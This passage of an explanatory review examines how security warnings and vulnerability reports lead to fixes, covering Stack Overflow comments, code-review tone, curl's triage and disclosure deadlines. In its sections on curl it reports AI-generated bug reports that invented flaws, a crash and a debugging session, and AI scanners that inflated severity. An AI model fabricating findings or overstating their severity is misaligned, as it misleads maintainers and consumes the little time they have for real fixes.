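Reviewers may also reject a warning that a user tries to edit into an answer. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) examined 690 rejected edits. In 137 of them (20%), users tried to add a question, a comment, an alternative solution or a note on the code's status. Some of these edits contained useful information, but reviewers expect to find it in a comment or a separate answer.

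### Votes and reputation

Readers who don't see a warning may rely on an answer's score or its author's reputation. Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, tested whether either indicates secure code. They examined 1,429 answers containing Java security code that appeared more than once on Stack Overflow, and judged 644 (45%) insecure.

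| | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5 | 14 |
| Average views of the discussion | 18,713 | 36,580 |
| Average number of comments | 2 | 3 |
| Author's average reputation | 18,654 | 14,678 |
| Accepted by the person who asked | 38% | 37% |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant, so a few very popular answers probably raised the insecure average. The differences in views, comments and reputation were significant but negligible in size. Votes therefore don't clearly favor insecure answers, but they don't help readers avoid them. Even users with a very high reputation gave insecure answers 34% of the time.

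Voters seem to reward code that works. The worst category was encrypted connections, where 70% of answers were insecure. A common piece of code in these answers makes a program accept any server's certificate. This gets rid of a connection error but removes the protection against someone impersonating the server. Chen and colleagues found 32 near-identical answers with this code, and the people who asked had accepted 13 of them. One answer told readers not to use the code in a finished product, six had at least one comment about the vulnerability, and the other 25 contained no warning.

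### Code that developers have already copied

Even when a comment leads someone to correct an answer, the correction doesn't reach people who copied the old version. A 2009 Stack Overflow answer contained Java code for processing XML, a format for structured data. The same code entered the search software Apache Lucene-Solr in January 2012. Years later, a commenter pointed out that the code had a known type of vulnerability that can let attackers read confidential data, and linked to a page about it. Someone fixed the answer in March 2021, but Lucene-Solr still contained the vulnerable version when Jallow, Schilling and colleagues (2024) checked it for *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution*.

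The researchers compared 1.5 million Stack Overflow code snippets with 11,479 popular GitHub projects and found outdated versions in 2,109 projects, 43 of which lacked a fix for a bug or vulnerability. In the affected projects, the warning on Stack Overflow came an average of 1,060 days after the code was added, and fixing the answer took another 296 days on average. These figures leave out warnings that never led to a fix, so they can't show how often people ignored warnings.

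Nobody sent the warning to the developers of these projects, so they may have missed it rather than dismissed it. Jallow and colleagues recommend tools that monitor Stack Overflow and alert people who have used the code. *SOSecure* (2025) describes a system that finds relevant past security discussions on the site and gives them to a language model to help it repair code.

### Tone in issue discussions

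*The Impacts of Sentiments and Tones in Community-Generated Issue Discussions* (Sanei, Cheng and Adams, 2021) examined whether tone is related to how quickly developers respond and fix problems. The study used software to classify 32,764 closed issues (bug reports, feature requests and other posts) and 192,956 comments from three machine-learning libraries.

Negative posts got a first comment after 6.6 days on average, and neutral ones after 8.7 days. Polite posts also got faster responses than posts without a recognizable tone, while frustrated posts got slightly slower ones. Developers may respond faster to negative posts because these describe more serious problems.

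The results on tone and time to a fix were mixed. Whether the original post was positive or negative made no significant difference. Issues with mostly positive comments were fixed sooner than those with neutral ones, and issues with sad comments took longer than those without a recognizable tone. One summary in the paper links sad comments to faster fixes, but this contradicts the paper's detailed results. For bug reports alone, the researchers found no significant relationship. Earlier studies of another issue tracker, Jira, had linked positive emotions to faster fixes and negative comments to unresolved issues.

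None of this shows that a friendlier tone speeds up repairs. Difficult problems take longer to fix and also frustrate people. The researchers included comments posted after an issue was closed, so some of the positive ones may be thanks for a quick fix. They also left out the "impolite" category because it contained too few posts, so the study provides little evidence about rudeness.

### Harsh code reviews

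Studies of code review come closer to measuring the effects of bluntness, but they focus on feelings and intentions. In *Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review* (2020), Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues surveyed 1,317 developers at Google about "pushback", their word for cases in which a reviewer blocks a change and the developer perceives unnecessary personal conflict. Pushback was fairly rare but had harmful consequences. Signs in the review records, such as the number of rounds a review took, identified most cases but also produced many false alarms. The study did not measure whether developers corrected their code.

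Gunawardena, Devine and colleagues asked 93 software practitioners to imagine receiving constructive or destructive criticism (*Destructive Criticism in Software Code Review Impacts Inclusion*, 2022). Women found the destructive kind less appropriate than men did, and it left them less motivated to keep working with the reviewer. Because the reviews were imaginary, these reactions show intentions at most. More than half of the participants had received vague negative feedback in the past year, and nearly a quarter had received inconsiderate feedback.

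*Characterizing Incivility in Open Source Code Review Discussions* (Ferreira, Cheng and Adams, 2021) examines 1,545 emails about rejected changes to Linux. Among the non-technical emails alone, two thirds were uncivil, most often because they expressed frustration or impatience, or called people names. The paper covers only rejected changes, so it can't show whether incivility made developers less likely to fix a problem.

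A reviewer can often stop a change from being merged, so a developer can't ignore a harsh review comment as easily as a harsh reply to a forum answer. The harsh tone may still do harm later, if the developer avoids that reviewer or leaves the project.

No published experiment seems to have varied only the tone of a security warning and counted fixes. Among the six versions of the email about exposed Git folders, a friendly note without technical details led to the fewest fixes. This is only a hint about tone, because the note also differed from the others in content.

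### Short comments and curt ones

A curt comment gives only a verdict, which the reader has to take on trust, but even a short comment has room for a flaw's location, its consequence and a remedy. Shanto and colleagues reproduce a good example, a two-sentence comment on an old Python answer. The commenter explained that Python 3 had deprecated the module in the code and named a replacement, but nearly four years passed before someone updated the answer.

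*An Investigation of Security Conversations in Stack Overflow* (Lopez, Tun and colleagues, 2018) includes a curt example: "Md5 is now completely unsafe." MD5 is unsafe for storing passwords, but it can still detect accidental damage to a file. The comment itself leaves out which uses are dangerous and what to use instead, although the surrounding discussion may have explained this.

Lopez and colleagues studied 137 comments on the 20 highest-scored security questions on the site. One question was about the advice against storing passwords as ordinary text strings in Java programs. A commenter asked for a source and could think of no reason for the advice "except maybe the most amateurish of threats." Another comment gave a realistic example, explaining that forensic investigators often copy a computer's memory before turning it off. The researchers found only a few appeals to fear and did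 not measure whether any comment changed someone's code.

The following two comments are invented for illustration. Both concern the code that accepts any server's certificate:

- **Curt:** "This is completely insecure. Never use it."
- **Short:** "`checkServerTrusted` is empty, so the app accepts any certificate and an attacker on the same Wi-Fi could read the traffic. Delete this TrustManager. If your server's certificate is self-signed, add it to the app's trust store."

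The first comment is correct, but a developer whose program works has little reason to believe it. The second contains a claim the developer can check by connecting the app to a test server with an untrusted certificate. Its last sentence matters because many people copy this code to get rid of a connection error, which would come back if they only deleted the code.

Adding "Did you even read the documentation?" would make the second comment rude without removing any information. Adding "Sorry to be picky" would make the first more polite but no more useful. An experiment on tone would have to keep the information in each comment the same.

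Warnings especially need an explanation when developers assume that someone else has taken care of security. One interviewee in *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) supposed that "another part of the system already dealt with it." A warning without an explanation gives such a developer no reason to think that this particular code is the problem.

Doing the work for the recipient may also help. Mai and colleagues selected 50 comments that nobody had acted on, used a language model to write the edits, and submitted them to Stack Overflow. Reviewers there accepted 21. Tang and Nadi used corrections from Stack Overflow to propose changes to 15 GitHub projects, and 10 accepted them. Both studies were small, had no control groups and were not limited to security, but they show that some old comments contain useful corrections that nobody had applied.

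### Colleagues and security advocates

Developers also learn about security from people they know. Xiao, Witschey and Murphy-Hill (2014) interviewed 42 professional developers for *Social Influences on Secure Development Tool Adoption*. Whether the developers used security tools depended partly on the people around them and on how they heard about the tools. Some of them trusted developers with a strong online reputation as much as their own colleagues. This could be risky on Stack Overflow, where reputation is a poor guide to whether an answer is secure.

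A later survey, *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools* (Witschey and colleagues, 2015), covered developers from 14 companies and five mailing lists. The best predictor of whether they used security tools was whether they could see their peers using them, ahead of how important they thought security was. This doesn't show that seeing colleagues use a tool persuades people, because some employers may require everyone to use it. The survey also measured tool use, not the number of flaws fixed.

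*Taking the Middle Path* (Lopez, Tun and colleagues, 2019) reports that developers prefer to ask colleagues before they look online. It recommends using online discussions to give and receive specific help without judgment. In the paper's interviews, engineers often understood how to prevent common vulnerabilities but could not always choose what they worked on. A blunt reminder that security matters would not give them time for the fix, but a colleague might help them get it.

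*"It's Scary…It's Confusing…It's Dull"* (Haney and Lutters, 2018) is based on interviews with 28 security advocates, professionals who encourage people and organizations to adopt safer practices. The title lists the perceptions of security that advocates have to overcome. To address fear, they try to build trust and are honest about risks while showing people that they can do something about them. They reduce confusion by avoiding unnecessary jargon and giving practical recommendations, and they use engaging presentations and incentives to make security less dull.

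The advocates were describing their own methods, often for audiences who weren't developers, and the study didn't measure whether those audiences became safer. Unlike most people who post warnings online, the advocates can also build trust over time. In the Stack Overflow discussions that Lopez and colleagues studied in 2018, 85 of the 109 commenters left only one comment. Readers who don't know the commenter have to judge the warning by the reasons it contains.

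## What makes open-source maintainers believe and act on a vulnerability report?

Private vulnerability reports often come from strangers too, but maintainers can rarely judge them just by reading. They have to test the claim, which can take hours, and most claims turn out not to be vulnerabilities. The best-documented case is curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the reports it gets. curl's developers try to fix every real problem, even one they don't consider dangerous, whereas many other projects don't fix most of the problems reported to them in bulk.

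### One report's path through curl

Triage means sorting real and serious reports from the rest, and curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets out the steps. Someone on the security team first confirms that a human has seen the report. The team then tests the claim and either accepts it or explains why not. It rates vulnerabilities as low, medium, high or critical, but doesn't treat some problems as vulnerabilities, such as small memory leaks or flaws in curl's test code. For each vulnerability, the team writes a fix and an advisory and requests a CVE number. Afterwards it publishes the report, even if the report was wrong.

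*A CVE dispute* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how one vulnerability report was handled. In late 2025, someone reported that curl could trust the wrong server. A website can use a single "wildcard" certificate for names such as shop.example.com and mail.example.com. Some builds of curl also wrongly accepted it for ".example.com", a name with nothing before the dot.

An attacker would have found this hard to use. The internet's naming system doesn't allow names that begin with a dot, so someone would first have to add the name to a file on the victim's computer. The attacker would also have to run an impostor server with a matching wildcard certificate.

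The curl maintainers fixed the bug on December 8, 2025, and added tests to stop it from coming back. They then decided it was too unlikely to cause harm to deserve a CVE record. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organization that settles such disputes. MITRE contacted curl in February 2026, asked for its reasons again in May and June, and agreed with curl on June 24.

The reporter got the bug fixed quickly, and the dispute, which lasted more than four months, was only about its label. Stenberg objected to the label because every CVE record leads security teams around the world to install updates, work that curl itself doesn't have to do. Anyone who measured success by counting CVE records would miss this fix.

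### Invented reports

In 2025, curl received many reports of flaws that did not exist. According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop", meaning worthless text from a language model, and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Even excluding the recognizable slop, only about 6% of reports (5 of every 80) were genuine. Stenberg suspected that AI had written some of the remaining reports too.

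These reports looked professional, and their tone was confident and extremely polite. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) shows one that named a dangerous function that did not exist and included a made-up crash and debugging session. In another set of slides, Stenberg lists excessive politeness and perfect English among the signs of an invented report.

Three or four members of the curl team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. With 5% of reports genuine, the team had to spend 30 to 240 hours checking 20 reports for each real vulnerability. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

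HackerOne, the platform through which curl received reports, lowers the reputation of users who submit bad ones, but this didn't help much because they can create new accounts. Stenberg therefore considered ending curl's bug bounty, which had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities since 2019. He worried that this would also put off skilled researchers, and that many people who sent worthless reports sincerely believed they were helping.

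curl ended the bounty at the start of February 2026 and moved its reports to GitHub. The move didn't work well, so curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

### A flood of mostly accurate reports

After curl's return, the invented reports almost disappeared, but the total number of reports rose. By April, the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16% (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, *curl up 2026 summary*). About another 43% of the year's reports described ordinary bugs, so nearly 60% identified a real problem.

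The end of the bounty may explain the change, since people who wanted easy money had lost their reason to write. But AI models were also getting much better at finding flaws, and maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Without a comparable project that kept its bounty, nobody can separate the two explanations. Invented reports didn't stop entirely. In a weekly email of August 14, 2026, Stenberg described banning a researcher whose AI had apparently misled him.

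AI involvement alone didn't make the maintainers reject a report. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that by October, every one of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent, and most were accurate. Many came with a reproducer, a program or set of steps that triggers the problem. Creating one used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's work, but an AI model can now do it after a prompt or two. A reproducer lets maintainers see the fault for themselves, so they don't have to rely on the sender's reputation or tone.

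But it doesn't settle whether the fault is dangerous. According to Stenberg's slides, each report takes hours to days of work, and better reports take longer, but the fix itself is usually quick. If each report still took 1.5 to 12 hours, the rise in the share of genuine reports from 5% to about 15% would have cut the work per real vulnerability by two thirds. The actual saving was probably smaller because better reports take longer, and there were also many more of them.

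### Forty-five reports from Anthropic's scanner

In October 2026, a curl maintainer signed the project up for OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches open-source code for vulnerabilities. On November 5, curl received an automatic email announcing 45 of them. Anthropic had rated one as medium and 44 as low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports what the maintainers concluded:

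| curl's verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner's accuracy therefore depends on what counts as a correct report. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified something that needed fixing, far better than most of the static-analysis tools described earlier. But only 11% identified what the email had announced. The maintainers lowered the one medium rating to low and 40 of the low ratings to none. They agreed with Anthropic's rating in the other four cases.

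Someone still has to check the reports. The one wrong report described correct code as flawed and proposed a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Earlier scans of curl had also yielded few confirmed vulnerabilities. In May, someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model sent curl's maintainers a list of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others described behavior that curl's documentation already explained, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits then spent a week on curl, apparently using OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues. By June 12, the maintainers were treating one as a confirmed vulnerability.

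The curl project made these judgments itself and had recently decided to tighten its criteria for low-severity vulnerabilities, so the 11% is not quite comparable with the 15% or 16% in April. Overloaded maintainers also have a motive to avoid classifying a report as a vulnerability, because each vulnerability requires an advisory and a CVE record. But anyone can read and challenge these judgments, and MITRE sided with curl in the earlier dispute.

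Stenberg's explanation is that AI models try strange combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens, and so find problems no user has run into. These can be real bugs even if no program would ever use that combination. He still thought the 45 reports were of high quality, though "way too eager" to call something a vulnerability. He added that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

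### Length and inflated severity

Stenberg's other main complaint is that AI-written reports are too long. They run to hundreds of lines, even for simple problems, and often repeat themselves. He thinks a good report begins with a paragraph in which a person briefly explains the problem, followed by the full details. In its policy, curl now asks reporters to write "in your own human voice" instead of pasting in long AI explanations. The developers who discussed the PyCrypto warning also found it too long. But nobody seems to have tested whether maintainers fix more flaws when reports are shorter.

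When researchers misjudge a vulnerability's severity, they almost always rate it too high. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls understating a problem "basically unheard of." He relied on this pattern when curl decided to handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public, because it makes someone less likely to publish a serious flaw by mistake. The team could quickly rate over 90% of submissions from recent years below high severity. As of May 2026, curl had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023.

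His remark is an impression, and it could be slightly too strong. If a reporter called a dangerous flaw minor and the maintainers believed it, nobody would record the report as understated. But it isn't surprising that reporters overstate severity, since they get more credit for a serious vulnerability and the maintainers do the extra work if the rating is wrong. Stenberg notes that human reporters also have trouble telling a bug from a vulnerability, so AI models didn't create the problem.

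Exaggerated severity ratings, like a scanner's false alarms, lead maintainers to discount the next high rating, even if it is right. Stating the conditions an attack requires should help, because maintainers have to work these out before they can judge the flaw's severity. In the certificate case, curl's maintainers concluded from the conditions that the bug was harmless in practice.

### Fix rates by route

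The fullest comparison of what happens to reports comes from the November 2026 review by Lbath and colleagues. They grouped programs by how the finder reaches the people who can fix the code:

| Route | Program | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the project's own workflow | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| Curated reports | Project Zero | 376 | 93% |
| | Big Sleep | 87 | 94% |
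| | FuzzingBrain | 62 | 58% |
| Bulk reports | syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
| | Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 24% |
| | Anthropic, after review by a firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| | Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |
| | XBOW, through HackerOne | 1,060 | 12% |

OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that feeds unusual input to participating open-source projects and reports the failures it causes. Syzbot does the same for the Linux kernel. Project Zero is a team of security researchers at Google, and Big Sleep is Google's AI agent for finding vulnerabilities. The OSS-Fuzz, syzbot and Project Zero figures date from before AI models were finding many flaws, so the low fix rates for bulk reports are not just a reaction to AI.

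The table seems to show that careful selection or integration gets flaws fixed, but Lbath and colleagues warn that the programs differ in several other ways. Project Zero mostly writes to large companies with paid security staff, while a bulk sender also reaches volunteers. Severity matters too, because maintainers have more reason to fix a flaw that lets attackers take over a computer than one that causes a rare crash. The age of the reports also differs. Anthropic's figures include everything sent up to early November 2026, so some maintainers had little time to respond, whereas most of Project Zero's reports were many months old when the fixes were counted.

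Reports also differ in validity, but that can't explain all of XBOW's low fix rate. Organizations on HackerOne had closed 886 of the company's AI-generated reports and judged 72% of them, about 640, to be genuine. They had fixed only 130, so most of the reports they believed had not led to a fix at that point.

The two figures for Anthropic make a somewhat fairer comparison because the finder is the same. Maintainers had fixed 25% of the reports that an outside firm had reviewed and 5% of those sent directly. Review may well have helped, but the reviewed reports could also have been older or more serious, or gone to better-staffed projects.

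curl did much better with the 45 reports it had asked for. Thirteen days after the email, only 11 of the 41 real problems were still open, so the maintainers had apparently fixed 30, or two thirds of everything Anthropic sent. Asking for a scan probably makes maintainers more willing to deal with the results. But curl also has people working on it full time and a policy of fixing all known bugs, so its example says little about other projects.

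Lbath and colleagues conclude that AI seems to help most when the people who fix the code also search it for vulnerabilities. Three software companies that scanned their own products shipped many times more fixes than before. A company can plan its search around the staff it has available to make repairs, while an outside finder who reports 2,000 vulnerabilities doesn't provide anyone to fix them.

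### A ready patch is not enough

Reporters can reduce maintainers' work by writing the fix for them. Akhoundali and colleagues tried this in their campaign against the copied web server code that exposes private files. For each project, they had GPT-4 write a patch that blocked any request containing two consecutive dots. Their program then checked that the patched server still worked and that the attack failed. They kept the patches small because maintainers had no reason to trust an unknown sender and would want to check the change themselves.

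The researchers sent 433 pull requests. Maintainers accepted 46 and closed 24 without merging them, though they wrote their own fix in four of those cases. They neither accepted nor closed the other 363 (84%). The researchers also wrote privately to 31 very popular projects, and 13 (42%) fixed the flaw. Together, the two approaches produced the 63 fixes among 464 projects mentioned earlier.

Even with a ready patch, the main obstacle seems to have been getting anyone to look, as it was with the emails to website owners. Nobody acted on 363 of the pull requests. Of the 70 that maintainers decided on, 50 (71%) led to a fix. Some maintainers had good reasons to reject the patch: three said they used the code only for development or testing, and one said the affected part wasn't in use. Another no longer maintained the project, and two took the report for spam.

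Patch the Planet, a program run by Trail of Bits, had similar results. Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers merged 69% of its patches but had fixed only 24% of the flaws it reported. The program may have written patches mainly for flaws that maintainers had already accepted, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of attaching a patch to a report.

The path-traversal campaign can't measure that effect either, because no group received a report without a patch. Some developers told the researchers that they would welcome a pull request but had no time to write a fix, so patches probably helped in some cases. The higher rate for private reports is also hard to interpret, because the researchers prepared those reports by hand and sent them to the most popular projects, whose maintainers had the most users to protect.

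Poor patches can add to maintainers' work. Some of the fixes proposed in reports from Anthropic's scanner were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to study the long report and write the fix.

### Checking findings before sending them

Finders can also do more of the triage. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects, or about 16 per project.

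This filtering costs far more than the scan. Stenberg's October slides quote an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, checking them would take 1,780 hours, nearly a year of full-time work, and cost about $128,000. Contrast Security sells security products, and the 30 minutes is its own assumption, but even at three minutes per finding, checking would cost about 40 times as much as scanning.

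When a finder sends raw results, the maintainers have to confirm them and work out the fixes. Lbath and colleagues therefore advise finders to send only confirmed reports, each with a proposed fix. They present this advice as their own deduction, and it hasn't been tested against the records. Two bounty programs now require proof with each report, but nobody has measured the effect.

### Maintainers under strain

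A correct report can go unaddressed if nobody has the energy to deal with it. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, burnout was the top concern about AI-assisted work on projects with more than 50 contributors, while code quality was the top concern on smaller projects. Maintainers of the large projects estimated that nearly a third of the code changes they received were low-quality or AI-generated, compared with about a quarter across all projects (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

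The survey covered proposed code changes, not vulnerability reports, and its category mixes bad work with good work done with AI. The figures are also estimates by people who may remember the worst cases best. Still, the same maintainers often handle both kinds of submission. About three in four already use AI tools to help check submissions. Others rely on contributors they know, which puts a stranger with a valid report at a disadvantage.

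curl's maintainers felt the strain even after the quality of reports had improved. In May 2026, Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his time on reports, and that his wife had for the first time expressed concern about his working hours. In July, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, describes immediate relief and time for neglected work. No emergency occurred, and no company bought a support contract to keep its access to the team.

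The maintainers expected a backlog of reports when they reopened, but they received only seven in the first week, one of which was a confirmed low-severity vulnerability. This suggests that few finders had saved up reports for August, though some may have lost interest or gone elsewhere. Stenberg acknowledged that it was too early to know whether attackers had benefited from the pause.

### Do vulnerability reports deserve special treatment?

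Open-source maintainers can normally ignore requests they don't want to deal with. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, taught new members that vulnerability reports were the exception. Reporters offered rare knowledge and kept it secret while the team prepared a fix, so the team owed them a prompt answer and credit.

Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that vulnerability reports no longer warrant special treatment, because anyone, including maintainers and attackers, can now ask an AI model to find such flaws. The knowledge is therefore no longer rare, and secrecy protects users less. The scarce resource is the ability to tell which findings are real, and a stranger can't help much with that. Valsorda thinks a security inbox now contains about the same proportion of useful information as an AI model's raw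 output. He had recently said that curl's pause went too far, but could no longer argue that answering reports was the best way to protect users.

Stenberg argues that curl can't ignore reports. A flaw puts users at risk no matter who or what found it, and failing to fix it would damage the project's reputation. Some maintainers also sell support under contracts that require secure releases. The project also can't dismiss every minor vulnerability, because a finder can appeal to the CVE program, and someone else may then issue a CVE record.

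Both men want to protect users, but they disagree about how maintainers should spend their time. Valsorda advises them to concentrate on triage, quick repairs and prevention, and to run AI analysis as part of normal development. Outside reports would be less valuable if the maintainers' own scans found the same flaws, but curl's scans apparently missed some. AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes at curl by May, yet the project still announced 18 vulnerabilities in June, more than in any earlier release.

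The wider evidence on Valsorda's premises is mixed. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscovered only about 5.7% of secretly held vulnerabilities each year. That share is probably much higher now, since freely downloadable models can find real flaws as accurately as experts. But if many attackers were already using these models to find flaws first, more attacks should come before a vulnerability is publicly recorded. Among the vulnerabilities that the US government soon listed as exploited, the share listed on or before the day they were publicly recorded has stayed between 24% and 30% every year since 2022.

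Curl's month-long pause supports Valsorda only weakly, because a project whose recent flaws were nearly all minor could easily go a month without an emergency. Stenberg's argument is strongest for widely used software with paid maintainers. A volunteer without customers has no contract to honor, but may also lack the time to check a scanner's output, so Valsorda's alternative could be just as hard for them to follow.

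## Do disclosure deadlines and the threat of publicity get software fixed?

A company that receives a private vulnerability report can ignore it without its customers finding out. Many people who find flaws therefore set a date when they will publish the details, whether or not a fix exists. Records of fixes suggest that these deadlines make large software companies work faster, although nobody seems to have tested this in an experiment. The deadlines have also caused bitter disputes with volunteer developers, and AI has made it harder to keep a flaw secret until the deadline.

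### Ways of disclosing a flaw

Some people who find a software flaw report it privately and let the maker decide when to publish it. In the 1990s, others lost patience with makers that did nothing and began posting every detail on public mailing lists, a practice called full disclosure. Coordinated disclosure with a deadline is a compromise between these two approaches.

| Norm | What the finder does | What the maker has to do | Main argument for it |
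|---|---|---|---|
| Private reporting without a deadline | Keeps the flaw secret until a fix is out | Fix it at its own pace | Attackers learn nothing from the finder before users can update |
| Full disclosure | Publishes everything at once | Fix it while everyone is watching | Users can protect themselves, and the maker can't hide the problem |
| Coordinated disclosure with a deadline | Keeps the flaw secret until a fix or a set date | Fix it by that date | The maker gets time to work but can't delay forever |

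The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which mediates between people who find vulnerabilities and the software's makers, normally publishes the vulnerabilities after 45 days. Google's Project Zero allows 90 days. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to the makers, allows 120.

Google Project Zero (2019) gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker releases a fix in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to update. Otherwise it publishes on day 90, unless the maker commits to releasing a fix within another 14 days. If the maker releases the fix in that grace period, the team publishes the details by day 120. When attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets only seven days. Google had made ten exceptions in about 2,100 cases. The best known gave makers 216 days to fix the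 processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

CERT/CC is more flexible. It may delay publication if, for example, the software's maker is progressing in good faith or the flaw affects critical infrastructure, and it suggests asking a neutral third party in difficult cases. Flexibility can prevent needless harm, but a maker that expects an extension has less reason to hurry.

Disclosure deadlines are an attempt to motivate software makers to act on the warnings they receive. The maker pays to write and test a fix, while its customers suffer most of the harm from a delay. The threat of bad publicity means that a delay could hurt the maker too.

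One objection to disclosure deadlines is that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Google Project Zero replies that its reports usually describe only one part of an attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found another way in. But Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes research by the security firm Kenna and the Cyentia Institute, who analyzed 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. They found that publishing attack code before a patch gave criminals a head start without making companies treat the problem as urgent. However, they studied only flaws that attackers went on to use, and ready-made attack code is more dangerous than a description of a flaw.

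### Patching speed after publication

The best-known study of how publication affects software makers is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang. They followed vulnerabilities from the early 2000s, some of which became public before a patch existed, and estimated that publication made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

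Finders don't choose at random which flaws to publish, so the result depends on how researchers adjust for differences between published and privately reported flaws. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzed the team's data from 2001 to 2003. Before adjustment, makers took longer to patch published flaws than privately reported ones. The post suggests this was because finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and makers patched those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that patches took about 35% longer when the report was private.

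This conclusion seems to be a misreading. The post uses a Cox model, which estimates the rate at which patches appear, so a 35% higher rate means that makers patched privately reported flaws sooner. For a flaw of average severity, the model's coefficients imply that makers patched private reports at 2.8 times the rate of public ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. The result is not a reliable guide, because the effect changes direction within three years and the model fits the data poorly.

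This weakens the case for treating "two and a half times" as settled, but doesn't refute the 2010 paper, which used a different model. Both analyses also measure what happened after publication, while a deadline is supposed to work beforehand, by making the maker want to avoid publication.

### Fix times under a deadline

According to Google Project Zero, Google's researchers reported flaws without deadlines for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. After the team introduced deadlines, one company responded 40% faster and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Google chose these two examples, and the companies may have improved for other reasons.

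The longest independent record comes from the Zero Day Initiative. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. They conclude that makers have kept meeting the 120-day deadline, but even with a median of 119 days, nearly half of the fixes could have been late. The figures also leave out flaws that makers never fixed.

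The median stayed just under the limit for eleven years, which suggests that makers plan their work around the deadline. Large companies can go faster. In 2026, Google's Chrome team fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days, and those whose reports named an AI system as the finder in a median of 16 to 26 days. But many companies release updates on a fixed schedule, and some might take three or four months whatever the deadline, or without one. If the deadline sets the pace, fixes should cluster shortly before it, and the pace should change when the deadline does.

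Project Zero's figures allow a rough test of whether fixes bunch around deadlines, because makers that miss the first deadline can get a second one 14 days later. Between February 2015 and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 in the extra two weeks. The team published the other 60 without a patch. So 298 flaws were still open after 90 days, and makers fixed 80% of them in the next 14.

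For comparison, suppose that makers fix a constant share r of the open flaws each day, so that the share still open after t days is e^(−rt). With 298 of 1,927 open on day 90, r is about 0.021, and makers would fix 1 − e^(−14r), or about 25%, of the remaining flaws in the next two weeks. Makers actually fixed 80%, more than three times as many. Part of the gap may arise because work started weeks earlier was nearly finished, or because a scheduled release was due, but so many fixes in two weeks are hard to explain if the deadline made no difference.

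Software makers also seem to fix flaws faster when the deadline is shorter. Only about 15% of the flaws reported by Project Zero, which sets the shorter deadline, were still open after 90 days, while at least half of the fixes for flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative took 96 days or more. However, the two programs report different flaws to different companies, so the deadline may not explain the difference. An experiment that randomly assigned deadlines of 60, 90 or 120 days would give a much clearer answer.

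Even if deadlines speed up the fixes they apply to, they may slow down others. Google Project Zero acknowledges that some companies have put its reports ahead of those without a deadline. Part of the gain may therefore come from moving staff away from flaws that could be just as serious. If everyone who reported a flaw set a deadline, software companies would have to hire more people, work faster or miss some deadlines.

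The Zero Day Initiative's latest figures may be a sign of such overload. The median for the most recent six weeks was 148 days, the highest in the series, but it is based on only 28 fixes and could be chance.

### Deadlines for volunteers

A company under pressure can assign more programmers to a problem, but an unpaid maintainer often has nobody to assign, so a deadline adds pressure without adding anyone to do the work.

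In May 2025 Nick Wellnhofer, who maintained libxml2, a library for reading XML files that Apple, Google and Microsoft all use, announced that the project would no longer honor embargoes, the periods in which finders and maintainers keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix. He would treat security reports like any other bug, making them public immediately and fixing the flaws when he had time. He was spending several hours a week on security reports, according to *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy* (Brockmeier, 2025).

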